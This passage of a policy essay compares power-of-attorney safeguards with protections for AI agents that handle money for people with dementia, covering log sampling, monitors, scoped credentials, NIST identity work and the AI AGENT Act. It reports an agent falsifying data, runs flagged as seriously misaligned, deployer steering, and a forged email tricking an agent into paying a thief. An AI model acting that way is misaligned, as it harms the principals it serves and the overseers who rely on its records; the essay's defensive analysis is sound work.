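To have a 95% chance of finding at least one case of abuse, a reviewer has to read about 3 ÷ (*r* × *d*) logs, where *r* is the share of logs that contain abuse and *d* is the share of those cases the reviewer recognises. If *r* is 0.2%, a reviewer who recognises every case has to read about 1,500 logs, the same number as for the payees, and one who recognises only half has to read about 3,000.

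| Share of logs with misconduct | Logs needed if the reviewer recognises every case | Logs needed if he recognises half |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 150 | 300 |
| 0.2% | 1,500 | 3,000 |
| 0.063% | 4,800 | 9,600 |
| 0.02% | 15,000 | 30,000 |

The third rate comes from OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, in which an automated monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs as seriously misaligned. In another test, Apollo Research, an outside organisation, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. At either rate, a few hundred logs could easily contain no such run, though neither figure estimates how often an agent mishandles somebody's money.

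Reviewing a sample of this size is affordable with software logs, unlike the National Research Council's interviews with payees. A deployer can select 3,000 logs in moments, and if automated review and follow-up cost $1 per log, the total is $3,000.

If a fault affects 20 of 10,000 users, a sample of 1,500 users will include about three of them. To help the rest, the deployer has to search the remaining 8,500 accounts, which is feasible when the records are searchable text.

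A reviewer may also fail to recognise a case because the log of a single task looks normal. The $300 alarm payment looks wrong only to a reviewer who knows that the woman has moved, but the agent may have opened the email about the move in January and made the payment in June. Reviewers would recognise such errors more easily if they sampled a year of one user's activity rather than separate tasks.

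### Access, a standard and a reason to look

The deployer is usually best placed to run such a check because it can obtain many users' logs at once. A relative who sees only one person's payments may still recognise a mistake that the deployer's software misses.

Whoever reviews the logs needs a standard of misconduct that fits the job. OpenAI's most serious flags for Astra covered conduct such as deleting data without approval or uploading sensitive files to unapproved services. A monitor that checks only for such conduct would not flag an unnecessary alarm payment. A household service would need to check whether a payee is new, whether a price has risen, whether two contracts cover the same thing, and whether a cheaper option appeared in the search results.

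The reviewer also needs a reason to examine the logs. Developers had detailed records of the 2026 incidents, but sometimes examined them only after another company's security failure. A deployer that earns commission on overpriced flights has even less reason to examine its own records, since it would be looking for evidence against itself.

Reading everything would also intrude on the principal's privacy. The log of an agent that manages a woman's email may contain her medical results and her children's private messages, including messages from people who never agreed to be monitored. A deployer could limit the intrusion by first checking only dates, amounts and payees, and opening the full log only when a payment looks wrong. This would miss some steering, because a cheaper flight that the agent rejected appears in the search results, not in the payment.

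Gilfix and Gicqueau argue in *How AI Fraud Alerts May Raise Banks' Elder Exploitation Risk* that when a bank's software flags a suspicious payment, the documented alert and the bank's decision about it may influence a later claim of elder exploitation. If the bank released the money anyway, the family's lawyer can ask what it knew at the time. The deployer of an AI agent could face the same question. That gives a deployer a reason to act on its alerts, but it may also discourage a cautious one from running the check, since doing so could create a record of an alert it ignored.

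## Which legal safeguards carry over to AI agents

If a deployer chooses not to review its own logs, the principal has only the law's protection. Legislators faced the same problem with human agents, and the Uniform Power of Attorney Act contains several safeguards that work without the principal's attention. It withholds some powers unless she expressly grants them, lets outsiders ask a court to review the agent's conduct, and allows a bank to refuse a suspicious request. The evidence for these safeguards is mostly expert opinion and case files, rather than measurements of how much abuse each one prevents.

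### Express permission for dangerous powers

Under section 201 of the Act, a power of attorney that authorises the human agent to do everything the principal could do still does not let him make gifts of her money, change who will receive her pension or life insurance, or rewrite a trust. He can do these things only if the document expressly grants each power. On the Act's optional form, the principal has to initial each of these powers separately, next to a warning that they could greatly reduce her property. An agent who is not her spouse, ancestor or descendant also needs specific permission to give anything to himself.

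The drafters chose acts that can deplete an estate without giving the principal anything in return. Paying the electricity bill also spends the principal's money, but the principal gets electricity for it.

The restriction has few drawbacks, but a daughter may be unable to continue the family's yearly presents because her mother never initialled the box for gifts. It also gives little protection against a nephew who sits beside his aunt at the signing and tells her to initial every box.

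Software can enforce the same kind of limit more firmly. South and colleagues compare two ways of letting an AI agent buy a flight. The user can give the agent her card number and tell it to stay within a budget, which works only if the model follows the instruction. She can instead authorise it to buy from a particular booking service that stores the card and enforces a spending limit, so that a thief who deceives the agent still cannot exceed the limit. A human agent who knows the bank password can make a forbidden gift, even if he faces consequences afterwards.

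South and colleagues also suggest separate credentials for separate parts of a user's life. A household agent could have one credential for paying listed bills, another for reading email, and none for changing beneficiaries. Genasci Smith and colleagues would prioritize credentials that cover a single task, expire soon and can be revoked at any time.

Short-lived credentials are a problem when the principal has dementia, because somebody has to renew them. If only she can do it, her bills go unpaid once she forgets how. Legislatures made powers of attorney durable to solve the same problem. If the software renews the credentials automatically, the expiry date gives her little protection. A relative could take over the renewals, provided the principal chose that person while she was well.

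### Outsiders who can ask for a review

Section 116 of the Act lets many people ask a court to review a human agent's conduct, including the principal's spouse, parents, descendants and likely heirs, her carer, a protective agency, a bank that has received the power of attorney, and anyone else who can show enough interest in her welfare. If the principal objects, the court must dismiss the request unless it finds that she lacks the capacity to revoke the agent's authority, for example because of advanced dementia.

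The English court files show why the list of people who can complain should be long. The elder brother who reported the sale of his mother's home was not her agent, and the judge distrusted his motives, but he was right about the sale. But a long list also lets hostile relatives bring weak complaints, which the family has to pay lawyers to answer.

The right to go to court helps only someone who already suspects a problem. For an AI agent, the principal could name a person who may read the log at any time without giving a reason. If a mother named her daughter, the daughter would see payments as they happened, whereas under a power of attorney she might wait months for an accounting. The daughter should have her own login, and the deployer should send warnings to her rather than to her mother's inbox.

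She should also be able to pause payments to new recipients, because otherwise she may see money leaving the account and be unable to stop it. This gives her much less power than control of the account would. If she misuses it, she might delay a payment to a new plumber, but she gains nothing herself.

This arrangement reduces the principal's privacy. It also fails if the person who set up the AI agent names himself as the reader, so a deployer should ask for a reader who does not control the agent's settings. A principal with no suitable relative would need a professional or a charity to do the reading, and might have to pay.

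### A bank's right to refuse

Banks used to turn away many valid powers of attorney, so the Act pressures them to accept these documents. Under its stricter version, a bank generally has seven business days to accept a notarised power or ask for further proof. If it refuses without good reason, a court can order it to accept the power and pay the other side's legal costs. But the bank may refuse if it believes in good faith that the agent lacks authority for what he is asking. It may also refuse if it has reported suspected abuse to adult protective services, or knows that somebody else has.

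A bank can use such a right against an AI agent only if it knows that it is dealing with one. With the digital credential that South and colleagues propose, the bank could check this, and also see whose agent it is and what it may do. They distinguish authentication, which confirms identity, from authorisation, which sets out the agent's permissions. An agent can pass the identity check and still request something its principal never allowed.

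The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, is working on how to do this. In February, a concept paper from its cybersecurity centre, NCCoE's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), asked what would count as strong authentication for an AI agent and how to issue and revoke its digital keys. In August, Fisher's *Back to the Future* (2026), published on NIST's blog, argued for a strong identity foundation. *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿* (2026), a summary from the Japanese technology site @IT, reports that NIST, too, warns against letting agents use their users' own credentials. Companies can avoid this by adapting existing standards. For consumers, discussion of how to tell a person from an agent is still at an early stage.

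*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), which NIST published on 27 October, sets out ten principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026), they call for each agent to have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and only the minimum access, which somebody can revoke. They also separate what an agent is permitted to do from what it decides to try, and require a record of its actions that it cannot alter. NIST drew on over 600 responses to a concept paper. It accepts that current technology does not fully meet every principle, and has yet to produce the practical guide that will show companies how to apply them.

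Better identification could make banks more cautious than the principal would like, because a bank that can recognise AI agents can also refuse them all. That would leave a woman with dementia who relies on one without anyone to pay her bills. Verifying an agent's identity also doesn't help the bank judge whether a particular payment is sensible.

### A second agent or a monitor

A principal can appoint two human agents to watch each other, but under section 111 of the Act, each can act alone unless the document requires them to act together. Appointing a second agent may therefore increase the risk of theft as well as the oversight. An agent who knows that the other is breaching his duty must tell the principal or, if she is incapacitated, take reasonable steps to protect her. If he does not, he can be liable for losses he could have prevented.

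In the English cases, one woman reported her stepbrother, who was her fellow agent, but in two other families both agents took part in the transactions the court criticised.

Supervision by someone outside the family may work better. In the National Research Council's audit, court-appointed payees misused money much less often than the others, although some of them may have been low-risk professionals to begin with. Outside supervision costs money, and requiring two agents to sign can delay an urgent payment when one is in hospital.

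For an AI agent, the second observer could be another AI system, but different models often make the same mistakes. Giving the observer different information may matter as much as using a different model. A second model that reads the same forged letter can also accept it as genuine, while a clerk who telephones the care home does not need to judge the letter.

Suppose 10% of forged letters fool the AI agent. If a second model misses half of those, 5% of the forgeries succeed. If instead someone must telephone the care home but forgets one time in ten, 1% succeed. These figures are illustrative, but they show that a simple procedure can be more useful than a sophisticated reviewer if its failures are unrelated to the agent's errors.

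The reviewer should also be independent of the deployer, which has little reason to look for its own steering.

### Targeted audits and incident reports

Small random reviews had found no misuse, but the payee audit found some by selecting people who showed warning signs. A deployer or regulator could select AI agents' accounts in the same way. Reasonable signs would include a user who has not logged in for six months, no named person reading the log, several new payment recipients in a short time, and spending with companies that pay the deployer commission. This finds more problems than random sampling for the same money, but it gives a poor estimate of how common they are.

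An audit catches problems only in the accounts it covers, but incident reports can also protect people whose accounts aren't audited, if somebody compares the reports. Genasci Smith and colleagues want Congress to make developers and deployers of consumer agents report unauthorised actions, financial damage, and major harmful departures from a user's instructions to the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency. More serious incidents would have shorter deadlines. They point out that proposed reporting rules for the most advanced models concentrate on catastrophic threats, which would leave out an agent that books an expensive partner hotel.

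The American government's existing guidance is voluntary. On 16 October, NIST and two security agencies published ten practices for incidents involving "super intelligence", the term that federal agencies now have to use for AI. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) explains that the agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or test agents. An unauthorised financial transaction can count as a "control incident" only if nobody instructed the agent to make it. The agencies treat an action caused by prompt injection as instructed, so a transaction caused that way does not count.

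That definition is sensible for studying whether agents exceed their instructions without outside interference. It would be a poor basis for protecting households, because it leaves out payments that a thief tricks the agent into making, and the principal loses that money just as if the agent had misread an invoice.

Reporting rules also work only if staff recognise an incident and record it honestly. Social Security's staff often recorded misuse as an overpayment because the paperwork was easier, and a deployer could similarly record an unauthorised payment as a refund request. A short form with a modest penalty for late reports might produce better information than a demanding form that employees try to avoid.

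### A duty of loyalty for developers and deployers

The safeguards so far limit or reveal what an agent does. Genasci Smith and colleagues also want to change the aims of the companies behind it, by giving developers and deployers a legal duty of loyalty to the user. The duty would apply only when an agent acts on a user's behalf, and only to the tasks the user has delegated. They model it on the 1974 American law on employee pensions and benefits, which imposes fiduciary duties on a company only to the extent that it performs certain functions. They would begin with health care and finance, where fiduciary duties already exist.

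The companies would have four main obligations:

- to disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent, such as referral fees;
- not to steer users towards their own products or partners in ways that materially harm the users' interests;
- to use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless she gives informed consent to something else;
- to obtain her consent before certain high-stakes actions, including some in finance.

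Only the rule against steering protects a principal who pays no attention, because disclosure helps only principals who read it and consent helps only those who can refuse.

Genasci Smith and colleagues also want public regulation, because they doubt private lawsuits over small, hidden losses would be enough to enforce the rule.

The consent rule is narrow because an agent that asked about everything would save its user little work. Repeated requests also lose their value, as Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands suggested. NIST's August post, as summarised by @IT, gives a similar warning and mentions an alternative in which the user approves a "flight plan" in advance and the system stops the agent if it departs from the plan.

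Narrowing the rule helps an inattentive principal. If his agent makes 360 payments a year and only four involve new bank details, he might read those four requests carefully. Narrowing the rule helps the shopkeeper with the tax return less, because he may study the request and still not know whether to agree.

The consent rule does not protect a principal who lacks the capacity to consent. A woman with dementia who is asked whether to send $6,000 to a new account may press "yes" because the message looks official, or because pressing it makes the message go away. The deployer then has a record of her agreement, which could protect the company by making it harder for her family to recover the money.

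Under power-of-attorney law, a principal can authorize gifts and beneficiary changes in advance by initialing boxes on the form while she is still able to make those decisions. An AI agent's user could likewise decide in advance which actions the agent may take alone and who should decide about the rest. If she names her daughter, the agent would send those requests to the daughter, who may have a conflict of interest. As a likely heir, the daughter has good reason to stop a fraudulent payment, but also some reason to refuse to pay for an expensive private nurse.

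### What the AI AGENT Act would add

The most developed proposal for such duties in the United States is Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), which first appeared as a discussion draft in June 2026. The official record of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) shows that Warner introduced it on 21 July as bill S. 5051 and that it went to the Senate's commerce committee. Genasci Smith and colleagues still described it as a draft in August.

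According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the bill would give users a right to appoint an AI agent to deal with large online platforms for them. Providers would have to register with the FTC, and the agents would have to avoid self-dealing, follow the user's instructions and act with the care of a prudent person. Users could not waive these duties, so a woman with dementia could not lose her protection by accepting new terms of service. The Uniform Power of Attorney Act is less strict because it lets a principal excuse some breaches in advance.

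Under the June text, each affected user would count as a separate violation when fines are calculated. A deployer that overcharged 10,000 people by $25 each would face fines for 10,000 violations, a much stronger deterrent than one customer's claim for $25.

The June text leaves several gaps for principals who do not supervise their agents. It applies to platforms with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers, so it would not cover a care home or most banks. The agent would have to keep real-time records, but show them only to the user, and only on request. Users, large platforms and agents could complain to the FTC, but the text does not mention relatives. A daughter with a power of attorney could probably complain on her mother's behalf, but a worried neighbour would have no formal route.

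The June text also forbids conduct that benefits the agent at the user's expense. However, it defines the agent as software, so this rule may not cover a commission, which goes to the company. This gap may matter little, because the same clause prohibits foreseeable harm and anything contrary to the user's reasonable expectations, which would probably cover booking an overpriced flight.

According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the bill also leaves open when an AI agent can legally commit its user to a contract and who bears the loss when a properly identified agent acts without permission. The firm adds that the bill does not deal with agents that control the user's browser and appear to a website as the user, as some existing products do.

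Like registers of powers of attorney, the proposed register can lend agents false legitimacy. A register helps a bank confirm that a document exists and that nobody has revoked it. But a bank clerk may also assume from registration that an official has checked the human agent's honesty, and so ask fewer questions. In England and Wales, a lasting power of attorney cannot be used until the Office of the Public Guardian has registered it, yet the abuse described in the English court files still happened.

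Under Warner's draft, a company could register an AI agent by declaring that it meets the requirements, and the FTC or an approved certification body would have up to 180 days to evaluate the declaration. A certified company would be presumed to be fulfilling its duties unless a complainant proved otherwise. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* observed that prerequisites for the scheme, including privacy and security protections when agents deal with platforms, were not yet in place. Genasci Smith and colleagues add that the draft does not require companies to adopt NIST's standard for delegation once it exists, and propose making adoption a condition of registration. This would strengthen the register, but a company could meet a technical standard and still steer its users.

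The bill's immediate prospects look poor. In a September interview with Reuters, carried in The Straits Times' *'I'm not a doomer'*, Warner said he thought Congress could achieve only "a set of safety protocols" in the short term. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that senators then left for the pre-election recess without advancing a comprehensive AI package. If Congress does not pass the bill before the new session begins in January, a member will have to reintroduce it. A separate House proposal, described in IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI*, would have NIST write standards for finding and controlling AI agents on government and company networks. Those standards would not directly help households.

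### A request to change a care home's bank details

To see how the safeguards work together, suppose that Ellen has advancing dementia and lives in a care home that charges $6,000 a month, which her AI agent pays on the fifth. On 3 March the agent receives a forged email, apparently from the care home, saying it has changed banks. The attached invoice has the right amount and room number, and the agent accepts the email as genuine.

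Without further safeguards, the agent sends $6,000 to the thief on 5 March. The care home emails a reminder at the end of the month, and the agent, which reads Ellen's mail, replies that it has already paid. It also sends the April payment to the thief. The manager calls Ellen's daughter in mid-April, after the thief has received $12,000.

Each safeguard would have a different effect:

| Safeguard | Effect on the first payment | Why |
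|---|---|---|
| Spending limit of $7,000 | None | The amount is normal |
| Credential restricted to approved bank accounts | Stops it | The bank rejects the new account |
| Verified agent identity alone | None | The request comes from Ellen's real agent |
| Bank's right to refuse | Stops it if the bank becomes suspicious | The bank must notice the new account or a mismatched name |
| Reviewer who telephones the care home | Stops it | The care home denies changing banks |
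| Second model that reads only the email | May stop it | It may believe the forgery too |
| Ellen's consent | None | She cannot judge the request |
| Daughter who reads the log | Reveals it later | She sees the new account after the payment |
| Targeted audit or incident report | Reveals it later | Staff examine the payment after it has gone |
| Court review | None | A court hears the case after the loss |
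| Duty of loyalty | None | The deployer gains nothing from the fraud |
| Registration | None | A registered agent can believe a forged email |

The restricted credential is the most reliable of these because it does not require anyone to recognise the fraud. But it fails if the AI agent can add accounts to the approved list, because the agent will add the thief's. Ellen's daughter should control the list, and before she approves a new account she should telephone the care home on a number from an old contract, since the number in the email may be the thief's. If she taps "approve" on her phone without making that call, the payment goes through.

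Security specialists call this kind of fraud a confused deputy attack, because someone without authority uses a program that has it. Biometric Update reports that NIST's principles are meant to counter it by combining careful delegation, minimal access, rules kept separate from the agent's own decisions, and a fixed procedure for granting access.

Verified identity would be a stronger safeguard if the care home also had to prove its identity. South and colleagues describe a hospital's agent and an insurer's agent that check each other's credentials before processing a claim. With a similar system, Ellen's agent could reject an email that lacked the care home's digital signature. A thief who had broken into the care home's computers might still be able to sign the message, so the telephone call would still be useful.

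The slower safeguards also have some value. If Ellen's daughter reads the log on 10 March, she prevents the April payment and halves the loss. A random check of 1,500 of the deployer's 10,000 accounts in March has only a 15% chance of including Ellen's, but one report of the fraud could lead the deployer to search all the other accounts for the thief's account number. The thief has probably written to other residents of Ellen's care home.

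Recovering the money is harder than it would be from a careless human agent. The daughter would have to argue that the deployer should have prevented the payment, and Warner's bill would not settle who bears the loss. The bill's prudent-person standard might help her, since a prudent person would probably call before sending $6,000 to an unfamiliar account.

With this protection, when the care home really does change banks, Ellen's fee may arrive a few days late while her daughter confirms the new details. The care home has to tolerate the delay, but this is a small drawback because such a change happens perhaps once in several years.

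A forgotten subscription needs different protection. If Ellen's agent is still paying $300 a month for the alarm in her old flat, the alarm company's account is already on the approved list, so the restricted credential allows every payment. A telephone call would only confirm that the bank details are correct. Her daughter, reading the log, is most likely to know that Ellen has moved.
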